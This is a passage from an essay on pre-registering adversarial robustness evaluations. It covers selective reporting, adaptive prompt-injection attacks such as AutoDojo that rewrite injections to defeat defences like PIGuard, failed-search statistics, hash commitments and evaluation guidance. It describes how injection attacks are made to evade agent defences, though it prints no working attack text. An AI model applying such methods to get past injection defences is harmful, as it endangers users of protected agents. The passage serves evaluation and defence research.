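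A plan filed before the experiments would have recorded whether the claim covered only static attacks from the start. It would also have listed the combinations on which the team meant to run PISmith, so that readers could ask for the missing results. It could also have specified what to do if a search found nothing, such as running it for longer, trying a second program or reporting the test as uninformative. The plan would not have made PISmith work, and the team might well have reached the same conclusion.

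The paper's comparison with SecAlign++ raises a similar question about baselines. The main results use a version trained for 313 steps, although 625 steps would have matched the number of training examples RAISED received. On a Nemotron model, the longer training cut the attack success rate against SecAlign++ on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% for RAISED. It also reduced the model's score on a programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%, and Dhouib and colleagues chose the shorter training to avoid this kind of damage. They report both versions, so readers can judge the choice. A pre-registered plan would have shown whether they set the rule for choosing the training length before seeing either result.

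### How a study could measure switching

None of the retests and diagnostic studies described here measures how often authors switch attack settings, but a survey could help estimate this. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggests that a similar survey "could easily be conducted in machine learning". It would need specific questions, such as whether the respondent had ever left out an attack that lowered a defence's score, because general questions would also pick up harmless omissions. Even the answers to specific questions would depend on respondents' memory and honesty.

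Public records would provide a check on what authors say. ICLR posts submissions online, including many that it rejects, along with the reviews, the authors' replies and revised versions. Many teams also publish their code in repositories that store each saved change with a date. A study could combine the two sources as follows:

1. **Draw a random sample.** The researchers would select papers from all submissions that propose a defence, and separately from those that propose an attack. Choosing papers that look suspicious or easy to break would make the resulting rate meaningless.
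2. **Record the attack configuration in each version.** Two people would independently list the threat model, norm, perturbation limit, attacks, budget, test inputs, judge and baselines in the first submission and the final paper. They should not know which version came first, and the results should be hidden from them.
3. **Classify the differences.** For each one, they would note whether it could flatter the result, whether the final paper discloses it and whether a reviewer had asked for it.
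4. **Search the code history.** They would look for attacks, settings and saved results that date from before the submission but do not appear in the paper.
5. **Rerun what is missing.** If the repository contains an unreported attack on a defence, they would run it on the released model and recalculate robust accuracy.
6. **Ask the authors.** A confidential enquiry could uncover innocent reasons for a change, such as a hardware failure or an attack that duplicated another.

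The reviews matter because a referee may ask for a different limit or an extra attack. Such a change is not the authors' free choice, although they should still disclose it. The reviews may also show that the authors told the referees about a change but left it out of the paper.

Rerunning an unreported attack shows whether the omission was serious. The attack might lower a published robust accuracy of 60% to 59.8%, which would hardly matter, or to 45%, which would. The researchers should run the code from before the submission, including its bugs, because that is closest to what the authors would have seen. A corrected version might reveal a weakness that the authors could not have known about.

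Comparing omitted and retained attacks across papers could help show why authors leave some out. Authors who drop attacks because they are redundant should mostly drop ones that barely change robust accuracy. Researchers could measure how much adding each omitted attack to the suite lowers robust accuracy, and how much removing each retained attack raises it. If the omitted attacks had the larger effect, selective reporting would be the more likely explanation, though some authors might still have had technical reasons for the omissions.

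A sample of 300 defence papers would give a reasonably precise estimate of how often papers contain an undisclosed change that flatters the result. If 30 of them (10%) did, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%. If none did, the true rate of detectable switching would probably be below 1%. Either result would be worth comparing with medical studies, where roughly a third have discrepancies in their primary outcomes, although that figure includes disclosed changes.

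The work would probably be slower than COMPare's, which did not require rerunning experiments. Language models could help extract the settings, but people would need to check the output and judge disputed cases.

Access to code has improved. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all thirteen defences they studied. But a team that uploads all its code at once after acceptance leaves no record of earlier experiments, and teams with something to hide have the most reason to upload it this way.

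Even when a code history exists, it may be difficult to interpret. Carlini followed SABRE's code through four versions in 2024. After the first break, the authors added a step that rounded the inputs, which the paper had not mentioned, and told him it had been part of the original defence. The fourth version removed the rounding, and they said it matched the original experiments. When Carlini ran that version's standard attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 100%, whereas the paper reported 93%. The two statements conflict, and the history does not establish which code produced the published figures.

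The study would also miss any switching before the first submission, which authors usually write after seeing most of their results. If they tried ten configurations and submitted the best, the first and final versions could agree perfectly. The measured rate would therefore be a minimum. A high rate would establish that the problem exists, but a low one could mean either that authors rarely switch or that they do it before anything becomes public.

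## Adaptive attacks and the limits of a fixed plan

Weak attacks explain many of the overstated results in robustness papers, and a registry could make them more common. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sound test of a defence needs attacks built for that defence.
2. Researchers find such attacks by trial and error, so they cannot list them before testing begins.
3. A plan that fixes the attack suite in advance therefore rules them out.
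4. A registry of such plans would certify weak tests and give them credibility they do not deserve.

### Why a test has to adapt to the defence

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. Random testing is far from enough to show that. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, whereas an attacker searches for the inputs that cause one.

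Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough to show that a defence is robust either, although a defence that fails against them is certainly weak. They were developed against earlier defences, and a new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as useless gradients. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell authors to work out why their defence might stop the known attacks, and then to modify those attacks or design new ones.

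*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, first with static attacks and then with six adaptive attacks that revise the hidden text in response to the model's behaviour. For each defence, it recorded the most successful attack of each kind. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model. Some defences with low success rates under static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones.

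Part of this increase may come from the choice of test cases. The static rates cover 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all of them would have taken too many resources, so the team used only 40, which it selected as vulnerable. With so few cases, the adaptive rates are imprecise. A rate of 50.0%, or 20 successes in 40 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. The paper also proposes its own defence, so the team had an interest in showing that the others were weak.

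*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a different method. Its program uses a language model to rewrite an injection several times, guided only by how often the earlier versions succeeded. The table gives attack success rates for four defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
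| PIGuard | Filters the text the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters the text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters the text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard performs best of the four defenses under the static attack but much worse than DRIFT under AutoDojo. Researchers who registered only the static attack would have reported the wrong ranking, even if they had followed their plan perfectly.

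The rates also depend on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to only 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a low static rate on that model is almost no evidence that a defence works.

Some defences remained effective under adaptive testing. Ma and colleagues grouped the users' requests by how much they left for the agent to decide. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group. Members of the team had helped design ROPE, but they had also helped design PIGuard, so favouring their own work is not an obvious explanation for the results.

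### How much of an adaptive attack authors can plan

The objection is right that researchers find many adaptive attacks by trial and error. AutoDojo automates that process. Ma and colleagues point out that people often guided the search when Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences.

But some of the adaptation follows from the defence's design, which its authors know before they run any test. If the defence adds randomness, the attack should average over many random draws. If it contains a processing step without a usable gradient, the attack should substitute an approximation. Carlini and colleagues describe both remedies. Most of the broken defences from 2018 had made their gradients useless, so their authors could have planned a test for this problem.

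Authors cannot plan their response to a result they did not anticipate. Suppose a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where a gradient-based attack fails. Since gradients give the attacker more information, this result suggests that something is wrong with the gradient-based attack. The right fix depends on the cause, which the team still has to find.

A plan that specified only "an adaptive attack" would also be too vague. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive methods, giving each the same number of runs on the target. Against DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time and the best of the four earlier methods 5.7%. The static attack succeeded 12.6% of the time, more than any of the earlier methods. A team using one of those methods could therefore have truthfully reported an adaptive test that made DataFilter look more robust than the static attack did.

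AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack, mainly against defences that were already weak, because its rules require a text that differs from all its starting texts. A good plan would therefore keep the static attacks and count a case as broken if any attack succeeds.

### Plans that leave room for new attacks

A fixed plan rules out adaptive attacks only if it forbids additions. Authors could instead register a minimum suite of attacks that they must run in full, while staying free to add others. For a claim about a single defence, the additions do no harm because they can only lower robust accuracy. Readers can still check whether a registered attack is missing from the paper.

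The attacks in a minimum suite need to differ from each other. Carlini and colleagues mention two popular methods, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, that are nearly identical except for the starting point. Running both is less informative than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

Authors could also register the search and leave its results open. They would state who will attack the defence, what the attackers may see and do, how much effort they may spend, when they will stop and what counts as success. The main settings of AutoDojo would fit in a few lines:

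- **Attacker:** Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrites the injections.
- **Access:** the attacker sees how often earlier injections succeeded, but not the model's parameters or the identity of the defence.
- **Budget:** six rounds for each combination of an injection's location and its goal.
- **Stopping rule:** the search ends after the sixth round and returns the best injection it generated.
- **Success:** the agent carries out the injected instruction.

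A reader could check afterwards whether the team ran this search as planned, even though nobody could predict the texts it will produce. Six rounds may be too few, but the reader would know that too. A search by people is harder to specify, but the plan could still include the attackers' names or experience, how many hours they have, and whether they gain anything by succeeding.

A third option is to register in two stages. The authors first freeze the defence and register the claim they intend to make about it, along with a minimum suite of attacks. The attackers study the defence and register their search only after that.

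Suppose a team deposits an image classifier in March and claims it is robust to changes of up to 8/255 by an attacker with complete knowledge of the model. Two weeks later, the attackers notice that one layer blocks the gradients, so they register a search that works around it, with a budget of 500 GPU hours. If the search fails because of a bug, they file an amendment and try again. The March claim stays on record throughout, so the team can't quietly exclude attackers with complete knowledge after a bad result, or substitute a patched model.

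The developers may want to repair the defence, in which case they would deposit a second version and report the results for both. After several rounds of this, the defence may resist only the kinds of attack that these attackers tend to try, so new attackers should test the final version.

This arrangement takes time and needs capable attackers who did not build the defence, and there are few of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to retest existing ones. Authors who attack their own work can follow the same two stages, but they must then try hard to break a defence they have just spent months building.

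### The comparison with adaptive clinical trials

Clinical researchers have also had to reconcile advance planning with flexibility. In an adaptive trial, investigators might start with two doses of a drug, look at the data partway through and continue with only one dose for the remaining patients. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that regulators and drug companies prepared through an international council, covers such a trial only if the protocol describes the possible changes before the trial starts. The investigators should specify when they will look at the data, what they may change, the rule they expect to follow and how they will analyse the results.

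The analysis has to account for the change. If investigators adjust the number of patients after seeing the estimated effect, then analyse the data as if the number had been fixed, the chance of a false positive can more than double.

The draft allows for cases in which investigators depart from their rule. In one example, they plan to continue with the more effective of two doses, but the interim data suggest that both work about equally well and that the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The draft generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the investigators depart from their rule in such a case. Attackers could likewise register how they expect to choose the next attack and explain any departure.

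The draft does not replace existing national guidance. In the United States, that guidance dates from 2019 and replaced a 2010 document (Mezher, 2019, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs*).

The parallel fails because investigators choose between options they listed in advance, such as the two doses, while attackers have to invent new ones. The draft does not cover unplanned changes or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, but an attacker who reads about a new technique halfway through the search should use it.

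The statistical reasons for caution also differ. Trial investigators need to correct for each additional look at the data, but researchers who propose a defence need no such correction for a longer search for attacks, because it can only count against their defence.

A paper that proposes an attack is closer to a drug trial, because extra attempts favour its authors. The FDA draft advises companies not to substitute an adaptive trial for earlier exploratory dose studies. Attack researchers could likewise explore freely first, then register only the final test on fresh requests. The objection about adaptive attacks hardly affects them, because they would finish the trial and error before registering.

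Finally, the two fields differ in which choice needs justifying. In its draft, the FDA asks for "a clear and compelling justification" of an adaptive design and says that the number of adaptations should generally be small. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies and European industry groups have complained that this takes more effort than justifying a fixed design. In robustness research, a team should have to justify running only a fixed test. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation "fundamentally flawed" if the evaluators don't try to find attacks that could defeat the particular defence.

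### How weak tests could still pass

Flexible plans answer the claim that registration excludes adaptive attacks. They do not guarantee that authors will search hard for them.

**A minimum can become the norm.** Authors who have run every registered attack may feel they have done enough, and reviewers may agree. Carlini and colleagues saw this danger in their own checklist of common mistakes, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warning readers not to follow it blindly. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in an evaluation they knew of, and they expected future evaluations to have different flaws. A registry's minimum set of attacks would become outdated in the same way.

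Even an outdated minimum would have prevented the worst cases, such as the defence that its authors tested with a single gradient step. But a minimum would do harm if teams that now go further stopped there. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. A formal requirement might not achieve much by itself, since Tramèr and colleagues still broke defences after adaptive testing had become standard.

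**Authors can tune a defence to a known suite.** If the registry's required attacks are public, a team can keep adjusting its model until it withstands them, and only then register. Carlini et al. warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. That attack may have been the strongest available when training began, but it probably no longer is, because the model has been trained to resist it. He et al. see a similar problem in language models trained against a few injection templates, which remain vulnerable to injections written in other styles.

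Two-stage registration helps because researchers cannot tune the defence to attacks that nobody has chosen yet. An independent body could also keep part of the test material secret, as Kaur recommends for requests that test harmful behaviour. Secret attacks can reveal that a defence has merely learned to recognise the public examples, but if they are static, they can't replace a search directed at the defence.

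Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does not, the original number was probably sufficient. This is a sensible check on a serious attack, but if it were registered as the stopping rule, researchers could easily satisfy it with a very small search.

Suppose each attempt at a request has an independent 0.5% chance of success. A team makes 10 attempts, doubles the total to 20, and stops if none has succeeded. All 20 attempts will fail about 90% of the time, since 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%.

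The doubling rule also fails when the attack does not work at all. A search that follows useless gradients finds nothing in either 100 or 200 steps. A plan should therefore require a minimum effort before the stopping rule applies, and evidence that the attack can succeed on some model.

The right minimum number of steps or queries depends on the attack. For the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that attacks using the model's gradients typically need 100 to 1,000 steps, but they mention a case that needed a million. Attacks without access to the gradients often need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so authors will rarely have a good reason to choose the smaller number.

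All three problems already exist without a registry, but a registry could add undeserved trust if readers take "pre-registered" as a sign of quality. A two-stage plan with independent attackers and a large minimum budget would deserve more confidence than most current evaluations. A plan that listed only four standard attacks would deserve no more confidence than the same four attacks do now, except that readers could tell whether the authors had dropped a fifth.

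### What a failed search shows

Suppose a team carries out its registered search and every attempt fails. If the n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, and lower when p is higher, so the team can state with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n. Kaur calculates that it falls to 0.57% after 520 failed attempts and to 0.14% after 2,100.

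The team can work out these figures before it starts. To rule out a success rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes, so a plan for 300 attempts could not support that claim even if all of them failed. Kaur proposes that evaluators pre-register the rate they want to be able to detect, the categories of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria.

The calculation is valid only if the tries are independent, and test requests often aren't. Many are variations on the same template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If 300 requests come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry roughly as much information as 158 independent requests. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

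Attempts in an adaptive search are not at all independent, because each builds on the last. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model 100 messages, adjusting each in light of the previous reply, has made one try. The whole campaign is the unit, and a second try would need a fresh start with another person or random seed. By the same formula, the upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 95% after one failed campaign and 45% after five. A team that counted its 100 failed messages as 100 tries would instead report a limit of about 3%.

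A single failed campaign can still be good evidence that a model is acceptable if the attackers usually succeed against weak models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of models with a high risk of harmful behaviour and 10% of models with an acceptable risk. Failure is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a risky one. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable models, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. An attack success rate alone cannot distinguish these cases because it does not show how often the same attack breaks acceptable models.

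To estimate the rate for weak models, researchers need a positive control, a model they know to be vulnerable. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the weakness. Carlini and colleagues advise testing a new attack first on defences already known to be broken. In the RAISED experiments, PISmith's reward stayed at zero for most combinations, and a positive control would have helped to show whether PISmith could find working injections under those conditions.

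The control should resemble the defence under test. An attack may easily break an undefended classifier but fail on a defended one because a new layer blocks its gradients, so success on the undefended model would give false reassurance. A better control would keep that layer and remove the parts that are supposed to provide robustness. If the attack fails on this model too, the layer is probably interfering with the attack. A language model may also behave differently from the control if it detects that it is being tested, which would make the failed search weaker evidence than calculated.

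These calculations cover only the attacks that the team tried. PIGuard blocked every static injection on GPT-4o-mini, and no number of further tries with the same static attack would have revealed the 28.0% success rate that AutoDojo achieved. More tries make the estimate for one attack more precise, but they don't put an upper bound on the success rate of a different attack.

Only a mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. Existing proofs typically show just that no change within a given ε can alter the model's answer on a specific set of inputs. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but noted in 2019 that they usually required specially designed networks and that the best defences without proofs often had far greater estimated robustness. For most defences, the best available evidence is therefore a failed search for attacks, and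 its value depends on how capable the attackers were and how hard they tried.

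## Proving that a plan came before the results

A registered plan restrains authors only if they file it before they know the results. Robustness researchers can attack a saved model on their own machines, sometimes in minutes, so they can test first and register afterwards without anyone else knowing.

### Registering after the run

Post-registration means registering a plan after running the evaluation and presenting it as if it had been written beforehand. Trial investigators also register late, but readers can usually tell by comparing the registration date with the date of first enrolment. The entry for an attack configuration would have a registration date but no other date to compare it with.

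Knowing the results early also helps robustness researchers more than it helps trial investigators. Suppose investigators secretly try a treatment on 50 patients, compare them with 50 others, and register the outcome that looked best. If about half the patients in each group recover, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 10 percentage points, so the favourable result may well not recur in the real trial.

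Because a saved model does not change between runs, a team can try ten attack suites on 1,000 images, register the one that left robust accuracy at 60%, and get almost exactly 60% again when it reruns that suite on the same images. On 1,000 new images, the result would typically differ by about two points. Testing on new images will not reveal whether the registered suite lacks the one attack that would lower the score to 45%.

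Two kinds of safeguard make it harder to register a plan after the results are known (post-registration). Reviewers can require changes to the plan, so that the authors' existing results no longer match it, or a third party can withhold part of the test until the plan is on file. A timestamp doesn't prevent post-registration, but it is easy to add and stops authors from rewriting the plan later.

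### How a cryptographic commitment works

A cryptographic commitment lets authors fix a plan, keep it secret and prove later that they have not altered it. For a robustness paper, the steps would be:

1. The authors write the plan in a file. It might specify 1,000 listed CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack with 500 steps and 10 restarts.
2. They compute the file's hash. The standard function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number that people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the plan gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
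3. They send the hash to an independent time-stamping authority, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The authority never sees the plan.
4. They run the evaluation.
5. They publish the plan and the signed timestamp with the paper. Readers compute the hash of the published plan and check that it matches the one the authority signed.

The hash hides the plan only if outsiders cannot guess the plan. A rival who knows the usual format could hash every plausible plan and look for a match. Six settings with ten options each give a million possible plans, which an ordinary laptop can hash in seconds. Authors can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before they hash it.

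PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), a small open project from 2026, automates the procedure. Falsify, the Estonian company behind it, provides software that reads a short file containing a metric, a threshold, a hash of the dataset and a random seed. The software converts the file to a standard form before hashing it, since a stray space would otherwise change the result. In the company's demonstration, somebody locks a plan that requires an accuracy of 0.85 and then lowers the figure to 0.80. The new hash doesn't match the original, and the program outputs "TAMPERED".

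### What the timestamp leaves open

A valid timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain time. Falsify states plainly that it does not show whether the run came later, whether the reported result is true or whether the threshold was a sensible one. Two teams could therefore publish equally valid receipts after very different weeks:

| Day | Team that plans first | Team that post-registers |
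|---|---|---|
| Monday | Writes the plan | Tests ten configurations |
| Tuesday | Timestamps the plan | Writes a plan for the most flattering one and timestamps it |
| Wednesday | Runs the evaluation | Runs that configuration again |
| Thursday | Publishes the result, plan and receipt | Publishes the result, plan and receipt |

The receipt also does not show that the reported run followed the plan. In PRML, the user types in the observed result and the program compares it with the threshold. A user who measured 0.71 could enter 0.93 and pass. If the authors release the model, code and outputs, readers can catch this by repeating the run. They cannot use the same material to rule out an earlier unreported run, which may leave no trace in it.

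A team could also timestamp hashes of ten different configurations, run them all and reveal only the plan that gave the best result. Making ten hashes takes hardly more work than making one. PRML's registry has a sealed option that publishes only the hash and its timestamps, so readers would not learn what the other nine plans contained. To prevent this, a registry would have to link every entry to a named team and eventually publish the contents of all its entries.

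Commitments are more useful against changes that authors make after the timestamp. In the dispute over which attacks SABRE's developers had meant it to resist, a timestamped threat model would have shown what they had claimed before the dispute, even if they had written it after running every test.

This works only if the plan is detailed enough. None of the settings in PRML's basic format describes an attack, so a team would also need to hash a fuller document. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, a proposal from May 2026, comes closer to specifying an attack configuration. It covers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one training example. A model's publisher would sign a list of test protocols, each with a version number and a threat model, and accept them as fair ways to refute its privacy claim. The publisher could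 still try many protocols privately and list only those that the model passes.

At least one published robustness evaluation has used PRML. Falsify evaluated SynthID-Text, a method that hides a detectable signal in generated text, and timestamped six pass criteria on 11 October 2026. The results met the criteria in 8 of 12 outcomes. The company published every output, so outsiders can repeat the scoring. The timestamp confirms the date of the criteria, but readers have only the company's word that the main run started afterwards.

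Most of what is known about PRML comes from people with an interest in promoting it. *independent cryptographic review of prml* is a solo developer's appeal for $6,000 to fund an outside review. The developer wrote both the specification and its four implementations. One question for the reviewers is whether a sealed commitment can open as two different plans, which would let an author choose between them after seeing the results.

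Few others have taken part so far. The project publicly predicted that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days, and in May 2026 it recorded that none had. Falsify also acknowledges that no independent implementation exists. These are weaknesses of one young project. Authors can use hashing and time-stamping, both standard techniques, without PRML.

### Pre-registration experiments in machine learning

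NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021. As Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), these were really registered reports, because reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments. Organisers of such workshops must find qualified reviewers for plans as well as finished papers.

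Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter procedure with two forms and no reviewers. Researchers complete the first form before they train a model, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They complete the second before they test the finished model, stating how they trained it, what they changed from the first plan and whether they have already accessed the test data.

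The first form matters because how impressive a result looks can depend on the choice of measure. In an earlier study they cite, a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times, but it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Few posts reach ten shares, so a model can achieve high accuracy by almost always predicting that a post won't.

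To see how people would use the forms, the team held 90-minute sessions in which six doctoral students tried to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The interviewers gave the students the test data only after they had completed the second form, so all six could truthfully answer that they had not seen it. This provided an external starting point, much like the first enrolment in a trial.

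A robustness evaluation can have such a starting point if somebody else holds the test inputs or chooses the attacks, but not if it uses the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which anyone can download. One student raised the related problem that researchers may already know a dataset from an earlier project or from other people's papers. Researchers who use a public benchmark would often have to answer yes to the question about previous access.

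The interviewers also asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three of the six described steps that reused the test data, such as adjusting the model and repeating the test. If they reported only the final score, it would be too optimistic. Two of these three had nevertheless seen benefits in pre-registration. Two students also thought they should be able to keep revising a registered plan as they went along.

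Six students from one university cannot show how common such misunderstandings are, and the 90-minute limit left little time to explain the method. But the sessions suggest that researchers can spoil a test without meaning to deceive anyone. Pre-registration is better suited to this problem than to deliberate fraud. Several students settled on one way of handling the data only because the form, or a reminder from the interviewers, made them choose. One later preferred a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one.

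The students recognised that the forms could not stop someone determined to cheat. One observed that a researcher could register a plan and depart from it unnoticed. Another suggested keeping a time-stamped log of each action during data preparation and training. In robustness research, logs from a shared computing cluster would show earlier attack runs there, but researchers could have run other attacks on a different machine.

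Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could save the two forms in their code repository. This would take almost no effort, but the date on a saved change normally comes from the author's own computer, and the author can set it to any value. So the forms would still need a timestamp from somebody else.

Journals showed little interest in reviewing plans in advance. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist, checked the submission guidelines of the twenty top-ranked AI journals for a column in *AI Magazine*. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none supported registered reports. A search of *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal, found no registered reports on AI either. The online column is undated, but its newest reference is from 2019 and it does not mention the NeurIPS workshops, so its count is probably several years old.

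Gundersen found no convincing reason for the absence of registered reports in AI. An earlier survey had classified 81% of papers at top AI conferences as experimental, so the format could apply to much of the field's research. Conference schedules are a more serious obstacle. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review, whereas a registered report needs one review before the experiments and another after them. A conference could accept plans in one cycle and results in the next, but it would then have to decide what to do with authors who had not finished. Gundersen therefore recommends the format for journals and does not press conferences to adopt it.

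Authors racing to publish a new idea may also be unwilling to wait for a first review. In robustness research, a rival could publish the same attack in the meantime. A sealed timestamp protects the record of who had the idea first, but it does not make the review faster.

### PREP-Eval

The most detailed protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations is PREP-Eval. Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

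1. Set the goals and objectives.
2. Design the evaluation and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan.
4. Collect the data.
5. Analyse them.
6. Draw conclusions and review the process.

Evaluators first register the plan at the end of phase 3 by depositing it in a time-stamped repository. At the end of phase 6, they register again, adding the final report and explaining every departure from the plan. They may keep the first deposit private or show it only to selected reviewers, for example if the plan contains sensitive information. Pilot tests come in phase 4, after the first registration, so evaluators document any changes they make because of a pilot.

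Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages post-registration because others can comment on the plan and ask for changes. If an auditor requires even a minor change, evaluators who have secretly finished their experiments can no longer present the old results as the outcome of the approved plan.

Asking for changes to a plan is most effective at preventing registration after the results are known when experiments are expensive to repeat. A psychologist who has to change a questionnaire must recruit new participants, while a team that has to change the number of attack steps may need only another night of computing and already knows roughly what the change will do from its earlier results. Reviewers of a robustness plan would make late registration harder by asking for a different kind of attack, because the team may not have tried it and could not be sure of the result.

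Some robustness tests, including GCG runs with default settings, are expensive enough that ordinary changes matter. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* suggests that rising computing costs should make early feedback attractive to researchers, since they would learn of a design flaw before paying for the experiment.

The protocol has not yet been tested in practice. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, including a search for prompts that make the language model GPT-3 produce false statements. Five cases apply the protocol to studies that other researchers had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases therefore show how to fill in the forms, but not whether registering a plan changes what evaluators do or report. PREP-Eval also leaves open who would run a permanent repository of plans.

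The protocol's designers advise against using it for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations whose methods everyone already agrees on. A standard AutoAttack run for a leaderboard might count as routine, and the early search for a new attack is exploratory. The protocol would fit better once a team has finished a defence or attack and wants others to rely on its measured performance.

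A time-stamped plan shows what evaluators intended to report as of the date they deposited it. If a developer can run the evaluation in private, readers still have to trust the evaluators about what they had run before that date. For such evaluations, Carro and colleagues claim too much when they write in their conclusion that a time-stamped plan lets the community be sure that evaluators did not use questionable practices to make a model look better.

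### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to recommend that evaluators define their aims before they test. On 30 January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST invited comments until 31 March.

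*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under the draft, evaluators should begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. The announcement does not mention pre-registration. Documenting these first fixes the purpose of a test, but an evaluator could still choose the attacks, the budget or the pass mark after seeing some scores.

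The draft is also mainly about what models can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's remark that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The draft's glossary defines robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. That includes reworded questions and failed connections as well as deliberate attacks, so the remark doesn't explain how to plan an adversarial test.

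In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This guidance builds on the draft and is more explicit about the order of events. The network tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to refer to this in their reports.

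It also covers evaluators who refine a test as they go, for example by rewriting prompts to find a model's best performance. They should document each iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the results differed. Attack researchers could use the same rule. A complete list of attempts would be more informative than a timestamp because it would show how many configurations they tried before choosing one. But the researchers would keep the list themselves, so readers could not tell whether it was complete.

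The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes adversarial testing, even automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. An attack registry would cover these tests. The network says it may address such areas in future.

### The empty field in Evaluation Cards

The reporting framework Evaluation Cards, published in June 2026, has a field for pre-registration. Falsify reports that this field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection, which seems to show that nobody pre-registers AI evaluations. The company uses the figure to argue that AI evaluation needs a tool like PRML.

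The figure is less informative than it looks, because Reuel and colleagues did not ask evaluators whether they had filed a plan, and the data sources they used were unlikely to record it. Their information on benchmarks came from cards that a language model had compiled from online catalogues, repositories and papers. Information on individual runs came from a community database of results and settings, and information on models came from public catalogues. The only item developers could volunteer themselves was whether a model or benchmark was still maintained.

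The field could therefore be filled only if a benchmark's documentation mentioned a pre-registration and the automated process detected it, so a plan that appeared only in a separate registry would have been missed. The count also covers benchmarks rather than individual tests run on them. If a team pre-registers a test of a model on someone else's benchmark, that benchmark's documentation would have no reason to mention the plan.

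Other gaps in the collection confirm that a field can be empty even when the thing it describes exists. Every test of a language model uses a prompt and generation settings, yet Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, so a zero for a rare practice is hardly surprising.

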